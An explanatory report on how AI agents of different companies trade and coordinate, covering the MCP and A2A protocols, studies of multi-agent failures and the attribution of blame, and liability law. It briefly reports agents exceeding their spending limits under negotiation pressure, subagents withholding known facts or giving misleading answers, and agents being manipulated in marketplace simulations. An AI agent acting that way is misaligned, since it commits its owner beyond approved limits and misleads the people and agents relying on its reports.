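| Arrangement | Loss in the model | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides its own part after messages that nobody can check | 0.500 | $50,000 |
| A neutral centre decides, using reports that it can't check | 0.460 | $46,000 |
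| Each company decides its own part, and both can check the messages | 0.444 | $44,400 |
| A neutral centre decides, using reports that it can check | 0.400 | $40,000 |
| One company decides both parts in its own interest | 1.000 | $100,000 |
| A contract fixes both parts at the usual figure | 1.000 | $100,000 |

At this bias, a neutral centre that can't check reports saves about 8%, and no other value of δ saves noticeably more. Checkable messages save more without any centre. So the two companies would do well to agree on what each can inspect before they look for a neutral centre.

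### Four substitutes

The simplest substitute is a lead firm, where one company, usually the larger, sets the terms for both. If the furniture maker sets both numbers at 220, the trucks run full and the clinics have 20 chairs in the corridor. In the symmetric model this doubles the loss, but in Rantakari's version with unequal divisions it adds little loss if the storeroom can take any number of chairs that the clinics know in advance.

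A neutral platform, such as an online marketplace, can collect both companies' figures and apply a published rule. Unlike headquarters in the firm model, it can commit to the rule by writing it in code. It may also be able to check reports, for example by asking the haulier how many chairs arrived. But a platform that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to encourage sales that one side will regret. Both sides also have to trust the platform with figures that they hide from each other.

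A contract that fixes the number at 200 prevents mismatches but wastes truck space, which is why it does badly in the table. A better contract lets the furniture maker load up to 220 chairs if it pays the clinics a fee, such as $15, for each chair over 200. If each extra chair costs the clinics $15, the furniture maker bears that cost and chooses as well as an unbiased party would. The clinics have a reason to claim that the cost is $30, so the figure has to come from something both companies can verify.

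Repeated dealing can make honesty pay without a contract. Let G be what the furniture maker gains from one false claim, V its profit on each later order, p the chance that another order follows each one, and q the chance that the clinics discover the lie and stop buying. Honesty pays if

G ≤ q × V × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a lie gains $300 and each order earns $100. If the clinics always find out, p has to be at least 0.75, and if they find out half the time, at least 0.86. The threat also depends on the clinics recognizing the liar. A seller that can come back under a new name loses little by cheating, so agents need lasting identities.

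### Calling a tool and delegating to an agent

Two open protocols standardize how agents connect to things outside their system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The furniture maker could run an MCP server with a tool that returns the current stock of a chair. Any agent that uses the protocol and has access can find and call that tool.

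Until recently, an agent and an MCP server began with a handshake and then kept a session open. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July 2026 removed both, and each request now carries the version and capability information the server needs. If the server has to remember something between calls, such as a half-filled order, it gives the agent a reference number to include in the next call. Any copy of the server can then answer any request, which makes a busy service easier to run.

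The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client, the agent requesting work, never sees its tools, memory, model or plan. In a tool call, the caller makes the decisions and the tool carries them out. An agent contacted through A2A can instead ask a question back, choose its own method or refuse.

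### A purchase, step by step

Suppose the clinics' agent wants to order 200 chairs over A2A.

1. Discovery. The clinics' agent downloads the furniture maker's agent card, a small file at a standard location on the company's website. It lists the agent's skills (such as quoting a price or taking an order), the addresses where it accepts messages, in order of preference, and the accepted ways to log in. According to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a client can also get a card from a registry or from its own settings, but the protocol doesn't define a standard way to query a registry.

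2. Authentication. The agent logs in with one of the accepted methods, such as a secret key or OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. It may then receive a fuller card with skills that the public card leaves out. The furniture maker could use this to offer negotiated prices to existing customers.

3. Message. The agent sends its request as text, a file or structured data. For a simple question, the furniture maker's agent can reply directly. For an order, it creates a task with its own number. Unless the clinics' agent asks for an immediate return, its call waits until the task ends or pauses, and Ghumare warns that this is a bad default for a job of twenty minutes. The alternatives are to ask for the status from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address for notifications.

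4. Task states. The task then moves through the states in the table below.

5. Result. The furniture maker's agent returns its output as an artifact, here an order confirmation with the quantity, price and date.

| State | Example | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The furniture maker's agent has acknowledged the order | The furniture maker's agent |
| Working | It checks the stock and the truck schedule | The furniture maker's agent |
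| Input required | It asks whether 220 chairs would be acceptable | The clinics' agent |
| Authorization required | It needs credentials that cover an order of this size | The clinics |
| Completed | It has confirmed the order | Nobody, the task is closed |
| Failed | Its stock system broke down | Nobody, the task is closed |
| Canceled | It stopped at the clinics' request | Nobody, the task is closed |
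| Rejected | It declined, because the company doesn't deliver to that city | Nobody, the task is closed |

The client has much less authority over the remote agent than an orchestrator has over a subagent, though the two arrangements look similar. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a request to cancel may fail, and the remote agent may reject any task. A closed task accepts no more messages. If 180 chairs arrive, the clinics' agent has to open a new task that refers to the old one, and the furniture maker's agent can reject that too.

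The specification also warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. The remote agent chooses which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss updates. The clinics should therefore require the price and quantity in the artifact and keep their own log of the conversation.

### Mergers, governance and payments

For part of 2025, several groups were developing standards for the same purpose. IBM published its Agent Communication Protocol in March, a month before Google announced A2A. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, on 23 June. Zuplo's *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (2026) reports that the IBM team wound down its protocol in August 2025 and began contributing the technology to A2A.

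AGNTCY, which aims to build what its supporters at Cisco call an "Internet of Agents", joined the Linux Foundation in July 2025. The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY* (2025) predicted that the foundation would keep both AGNTCY and A2A and let the community sort things out. That looks right so far, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) described a year later how its identity system works with A2A.

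The Linux Foundation announced a separate Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Its founding projects were Anthropic's MCP; goose, from the payments company Block; and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents (Enterprise AI World, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*). A2A reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and joined the foundation on 17 August. By November, version 1.0.1 was the stable release and 1.1 was a release candidate.

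Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) expects that having both protocols in one place will make it easier for companies to switch model providers. The foundation plays a role somewhat like that of Sloan's General Technical Committee at General Motors. The foundation's members can agree on a message format, but it has no authority over their orders.

Agents need a further protocol to make purchases, such as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 60 organizations in payments and finance supporting AP2 by April 2026. Another protocol, UCP, can use AP2 to record cryptographic evidence that the user consented to a purchase. This record would help the furniture maker show that the clinics approved an order, but not that the chairs were as described.

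### What the protocols leave open

A2A does not ensure that what agents report is true. A company writes its own agent card, and a signature on the card confirms only that it came from the domain it names. An agent can attach further data through an extension, such as a certificate of stock, but A2A's guide to extensions tells developers to treat such data from outside parties as untrusted. The clinics can check a delivery date against a haulier's tracking number, but a claim that the price leaves the furniture maker no profit remains cheap talk because they can't check it.

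Even within one company, the protocol carries too little information for some checks. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* is an account by Eon, a cloud data company that moved three specialist agents behind A2A. Its engineers found that A2A doesn't pass on the identity of the person who asked the question, so a specialist that must limit its answers to what that person is allowed to see has to get the identity some other way. A2A also doesn't carry enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. The engineers would still choose A2A again, because the alternative was to design a separate connection for each specialist.

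A2A also doesn't specify who decides when the agents disagree. Its task states include rejection and failure but not dispute. If the furniture maker's agent marks an order as completed and the clinics' agent objects, each has its own view of the facts and decision rights only over its own side. They are peers by this report's definition, and no agent above them can settle the dispute.

The protocol also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. Suppose the clinics' agent orders 2,000 chairs instead of 200. A record of consent shows what the user approved, but contracts and courts determine who pays to have the extra 1,800 chairs collected.

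Before two companies connect their agents, they should therefore agree in writing on a test for whether an order is complete, a person on each side to handle disputes, and a limit on what an agent can commit its owner to without approval. A program should enforce the limit, because an agent may exceed it under pressure in a negotiation, as some buyer agents did in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining tests.

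### Experiments with agents that trade

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, covers the whole course of a trade, whereas bargaining experiments usually start with a buyer and a seller who have already found each other. Agents for consumers and agents for businesses search for one another, ask questions, may negotiate, and complete transactions. The data about both groups are synthetic, so the researchers know what each consumer wants and can calculate the economic welfare the trades produce. They use the simulation to compare current agents with ideal ones and with markets that have no agents, and to test how easily agents can be manipulated.

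Search matters because A2A has no standard registry. Whoever runs the directory decides which suppliers the clinics' agent considers, and in what order, without having any right to decide the deal itself. In a simulation, researchers can change the search method while keeping the consumers and businesses the same, which is nearly impossible in a real market. But a simulation can't show how real companies will instruct their agents, or how much a contract or the hope of another order will restrain them.

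The haggling tests described earlier covered only negotiation, but they matter for companies like the clinics and the furniture maker. Private information didn't reliably help the side that had it, so a company can't assume its agent will turn inside knowledge into a better price. Training an agent on its own share of the gains did shift prices, and the clinics can't find out how the furniture maker trained its agent because A2A hides the model.

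### How much agents of different companies really work together

Supporters of these protocols say that agents are moving from working in isolation to cooperating across companies. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organizations supported A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier, and that it was in production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. The organizations supporting A2A include the large cloud companies that sell services for running agents, and an organization can support a standard without sending any tasks to another company.

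Published agent cards are a more direct sign of use. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page in the APIs.io directory, lists 421 providers with a card. Of these cards, 258 passed all the directory's checks, 124 failed an important one, and another 36 were at an outdated address where current clients won't look. APIs.io concludes that the format is fragmenting faster than it is spreading.

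That verdict rests partly on a doubtful test. The directory's stated standard is version 1.0.0, but it fails cards that list their addresses under the field name that version 1.0 requires, apparently because it expects the name from an earlier version. It also fails cards without a protocol version, which version 1.0 puts inside each address entry. Some of the 124 may therefore be correct. The sceptics still have a good case, because even if every card were valid, 421 is a small total for a protocol with 150 supporting organizations. A card also shows only that a company offers an agent, not that anyone calls it.

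MCP is much more widespread. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits and more than 10,000 published servers by February 2026. Downloads overstate use because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same software, and many of the servers probably serve only their owners' agents. But a rough comparison still suggests that far more agents call tools than delegate to another company's agent.

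The individual cases support the same conclusion. Eon's agents all belong to Eon. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* describes a case with two companies, in which the biotechnology firm BicycleTx evaluates FoldRun, a Google agent that predicts the shapes of proteins. FoldRun makes real decisions, since it chooses among prediction models and adjusts their settings. But BicycleTx helped shape the product and both companies want it to work, so the case resembles a customer testing a service more than a dealing between parties with opposed interests.

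In advertising, where buyers and sellers have opposed interests, the industry body IAB Tech Lab has published reference agents for both sides. According to Rijo, these agents mainly use MCP, with one company's agent calling the other's tools, and use A2A for conversational queries when a tool call isn't enough.

A fixed interface is often an advantage for the clinics, although Google objects that treating an agent like one limits its potential. A quantity, a price and a delivery date fit in a form, which leaves less room for misunderstanding or persuasion than a conversation does. Delegating to the furniture maker's agent becomes worthwhile when its answer depends on something the clinics didn't know to ask about, such as a half-empty truck that could bring 20 more chairs.

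## Finding which agent caused a failure and who answers for it

Suppose the clinics need 200 chairs and their agent enters 200 in the furniture maker's order form. The form takes quantities in packs of ten, so 2,000 chairs arrive. The clinics' developer may be able to find out from the logs which agent made the mistake and at which step. Which company has to pay for the extra 1,800 chairs is a legal question, and that company's own agent may have done nothing wrong.

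### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

The best-known list of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which derived it from 150 logs of seven agent systems. Annotators labelled logs independently, compared their labels and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the list to a larger collection of 1,642 logs.

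| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's requirements, ignoring one's role, repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
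| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking wrongly |

The most common single failure was repeating finished steps, at about 16%. Withholding information made up less than 1%, which is surprising given the hidden-fact puzzles. Annotators can easily see a repeated step in a log, but they can notice a withheld fact only if they know the agent had it.

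The groups are named after causes that may not be the actual causes of the failures in them. A repeated step counts as a system design failure, though a stronger model in the same system might not have repeated it. The systems also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the share of failures in each group may have changed.

The list also assumes that the agents work in one system. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. These teams fail in other ways, such as when no agent discovers that another has the skill the job needs.

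### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error in order to identify the agent that caused a failure, rather than only the kind of failure. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

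In their definition, the later steps also become correct. Taken literally, this would count any early mistake as the cause of the failure, even a harmless one, because a run with no later mistakes succeeds anyway. It is safer to correct only the one step and let the agents continue as they normally would. Their behaviour varies, so the developer should replay the run several times with the correction and several times without it. If nine of ten replays succeed with the correction and one of ten without it, the step mattered.

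Here is how the server and the client might end up with an empty calendar under an orchestrator:

1. The orchestrator asks the server subagent how the database stores dates.
2. The server subagent reports that it stores them as numbers and that conversion is slow.
3. The orchestrator asks the client subagent whether the calendar can show the server's dates.
4. The client subagent has read that the calendar accepts only text, but it answers yes.
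5. The orchestrator chooses numbers and tells both subagents.
6. The server subagent writes code that sends numbers.
7. The client subagent passes the numbers straight to the calendar.

A conversion at step 7 would have saved the run, so that step is a decisive error. But a full answer at step 4 would also have saved it, and step 4 came earlier. Step 5 was reasonable given what the orchestrator knew. The client subagent is therefore the cause, unless the orchestrator's question at step 3 was itself a mistake. If the orchestrator had asked which formats the calendar accepts, the subagent would probably have mentioned text. Careful readers could disagree about whether the question was a mistake.

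Now suppose the subagents are peers. The server subagent announces that it will send dates as numbers, the client subagent agrees, and each writes its code. The decisive error is the client subagent's agreement, because it had the fact that should have made it object.

If the peers never discuss dates and write their code at the same time, the definition no longer identifies a single agent, because either could have prevented the failure by using the other's format. The definition assumes that only one agent acts at each step, so when agents work in parallel, the "earliest" error is whichever one appears first in the log.

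A failure can also have two independent faults, neither of them decisive. If the formats clash and the client also looks for the dates under the wrong field name, correcting either fault alone leaves the calendar empty. These cases can occur under an orchestrator too, but they are more likely among peers working in parallel.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. An algorithm generated most of the systems, each for one question. The exception was Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

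The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it identified as containing the mistake. The table averages the results of tests in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it was not.

| Method | Generated systems: right agent | Generated systems: right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step |
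|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

The paper's main accuracy figures are 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The first came from a method that reads the whole log at once and the second from one that reads it step by step, so no method achieved both. On the generated systems, whose logs had at most ten steps, even the best step accuracy was barely better than a random guess. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

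Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent takes many steps and a method gets credit for the right agent even when it picks the wrong step by that agent. A developer who knows only that the web surfer failed somewhere in forty steps doesn't know what to repair. Knowing the agent can still help over many runs. All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, although they were often wrong about single runs.

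### Better methods in 2026

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that followed. Some train a model on many labelled failures, often made by inserting errors into successful runs. Others take a model through fixed stages, such as proposing a cause, correcting it and predicting the outcome. A third group traces which steps influenced which others, or changes a step and replays the run.

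*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier results each step used. It then lists suspicious steps, follows each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and has a language model choose the decisive error. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The table had included the film, so the error was at step 16.

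This table compares the new methods with older ones that used the same model:

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Best of five older methods | not given | 13.2% |
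| LongRCA Bench | The benchmark's own method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

On Who&When, a 2026 model (GLM-5.2) that simply read the whole log still found only 17.9% of the steps that caused the failures, so most of the improvement in finding the step came from the method. Deng and colleagues ran these tests themselves. The Who&When logs have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen the labels in training.

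The high scores on Who&When Pro are weaker evidence about real failures because the benchmark uses runs with inserted errors. Each run has a known cause, whereas a natural failure may have several. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another method on the same benchmark, had to remove data that revealed where the errors were. The agent and step scores there also cover different runs, which is why the step score can be higher than the agent score.

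The methods still do badly on long jobs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error, and the best method tested missed the exact step about three times in four. Later errors are easier to find. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), they tended to leave visible contradictions, while the failures of hand-built systems came mostly from early decisions about planning and delegation.

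Some disagreements over which agent caused a failure have no right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against benchmarks that allow only one label per failure, and collects labels from several experts along with their reasons. This approach suits the calendar example, where the blame depends on what one expects of the question at step 3.

A developer can also compare runs instead of searching a single log. For *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of agent teams and built a tool that lines up repeated runs of the same task under an orchestrator. It compares the runs at milestones such as "extracted the database schema", even if they reached them in different ways. In the calendar example, the useful milestone would be learning which formats the calendar accepts. If the successful runs reach it and the failed ones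 don't, the developer knows where to look. The researchers tested the tool with a case study and expert interviews, which don't show how often it leads to the right cause.

Before blaming any agent, the developer should rule out a broken test, a missing permission or an outdated file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends rerunning the work with one controlled change, such as a different test environment, to see whether the failure goes away. It also treats "unresolved" as the correct verdict when the evidence fits several causes, and warns that combining automated judges doesn't by itself make the result reliable.

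### What each architecture leaves in the logs

An orchestrated team is easier to investigate because every instruction, report and decision passes through one agent. Qi and colleagues list clear responsibility among the advantages of central control. But someone who sees only part of the record can blame the wrong agent. If the orchestrator repeats a subagent's false claim without saying where it came from, a reader who sees only the final answer will blame the orchestrator. A reader who sees only a subagent's faulty work will blame the subagent, even if the fault came from the orchestrator's bad brief.

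Estimates of the orchestrator's share of the blame therefore vary. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes 18 to 29% of failures to orchestrators and planners, while Zhu and colleagues, who sorted runs by hand, attribute about two thirds to them. The systems and models differed, but the rules for labelling cases like step 3 probably also contribute to the gap.

When agents work as peers, the cause of a failure may be spread over many messages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged several rounds of messages. Bad group decisions and failures to recover from errors were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures appeared only after agents had seen one another's answers. If four agents give up a correct answer because the others seem confident, each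 makes a small mistake, but no single mistake is decisive. For this reason, *BLADE* scores a debating team using labels that identify an agent and a round instead of an exact step.

| Team | What to log | What it lets the developer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Every brief and every report, word for word | Whether a fact got lost on the way down or on the way up |
| Orchestrator | The text in the orchestrator's context window at each decision | Whether it had the fact when it decided |
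| Orchestrator | The report behind each claim in the final answer | Whether it repeated a subagent's mistake |
| Peers | The sender, the recipients and the times of sending and reading for every message | Whether an agent ignored a warning or read it too late |
| Peers | Each agent's answer before and after it reads the others' | Who changed a correct answer, and after which message |
| Peers | Every claimed task and every change to the shared work | Who was responsible for a part, and who altered it |
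| Agents of different owners | The final terms, the user's consent and the other agent's identity | Which company committed itself to what |

Any team's log should also record the versions of the model, prompts and tools, or nobody can replay the run. When agents work in parallel, timestamps may be unreliable because clocks on different machines may differ. The software can instead number each message and record which messages an agent had read before each step. The developer can then work out which steps could have influenced which. As with other evidence, software that the agents can't alter should write the log.

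When agents have different owners, a fixed rule can sometimes replace the search for a decisive error. *AgentWebBench* (2026) simulates a user's agent that gets documents from the agents of many websites. It attributes a failure to the user's agent if that agent never contacted a website that has a correct document, and to the websites' agents otherwise. The rule is crude, but both sides can apply it to their own records and get the same answer.

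### The law looks for a person or company

An AI agent has no money and can't be a party to a lawsuit, so courts look for the person or company behind it. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and what the agent does within its authority binds the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program can't be an agent in this sense and treats it as a tool of whoever uses it.

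Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him. California later adopted a similar rule in a statute, AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm or that others share the fault.

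So it usually doesn't matter to an outsider which of a company's own agents failed. The decisive error matters more when companies argue with each other about who should bear the loss. The table gives a rough outline, and the details vary by country.

| Who | Usual grounds for a claim | Common defences |
|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | A contract that the agent made in the user's name, or careless instructions | The other side knew that the agent had gone beyond its limits, or consumer law protects the user |
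| The company that deploys the agents | Contract, negligence, or false statements to customers | The customer shares the fault, or the contract limits the claim |
| The developer of the model | Product liability or negligence | The deploying company misused the model, or the terms of service limit the claim |
| The owner of a third party's agent | Contract, and sometimes direct liability for work it took over | It relied on wrong information from the other side |

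### Who is bound by 2,000 chairs

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws that a United Nations commission adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The clinics therefore start from a weak position, because their agent placed the order.

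They may still avoid responsibility if the mistake was obvious. Under the model law, one side can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected that action. US contract law has a similar rule for mistakes that the other party had reason to know about. If every earlier order was for 200 chairs, the furniture maker should perhaps have questioned this one.

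But perhaps only the furniture maker's agent saw the order, and it is unclear what the law would then treat the company as knowing. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), when trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake and upheld the trades. That approach suited programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, but it suits language models poorly because their developers can't foresee each decision.

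### When the agents are a product

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts long doubted whether software was a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts it as one. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole, and if several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The injured person can therefore be paid without anyone first having to find a single decisive error.

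The directive covers only individuals, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost private data. It wouldn't help the clinics with their chairs, but it might help a patient injured by a faulty team of agents. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses. Good logs also make it easier for a company to show that its part worked.

In the United States, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised a similar question. A mother sued Google and the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, including the claim that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product was defective.

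A supplier may also be liable because it took over a task from its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she let the case go forward as a collective action on age discrimination. The theory is compatible with the *Restatement* because the legal agent is the company Workday, not its software. It could also apply to a third party whose AI agent makes decisions for customers.

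None of these cases involved a team of agents from several companies.

### Where legal scholars disagree

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge the people and companies that use AI by objective standards of care, since a program has no intentions to examine. A user would then answer for an agent much as an employer answers for an employee. Sharkey's *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) instead starts from product liability, which puts more of the burden on developers. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt uses agency law to describe the problem but doubts that agency law's usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on agents that act quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

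The first two positions differ mainly over who can prevent the harm most easily. The company that deploys a team chooses the architecture, writes the briefs and sets the spending limits. If Cemri and colleagues are right that the largest share of failures comes from system design, this favours holding the deploying company responsible. But if teams in many companies fail because the same model passes on claims without checking them, the model's developer could fix the problem once for everyone. The current rules let a victim pursue both companies in at least some cases.

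Negligence claims are harder to make when no single party caused the failure, because the victim usually has to show whose carelessness caused the harm. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Companies can settle much of this by contract. Besides limiting what an agent can order without approval, the clinics and the furniture maker could agree that every order states the number of single chairs. They could also adopt a rule like the one in *AgentWebBench*. The clinics would pay for the return if their agent didn't confirm the unit, and the furniture maker would pay if the agent asked and got a wrong answer.
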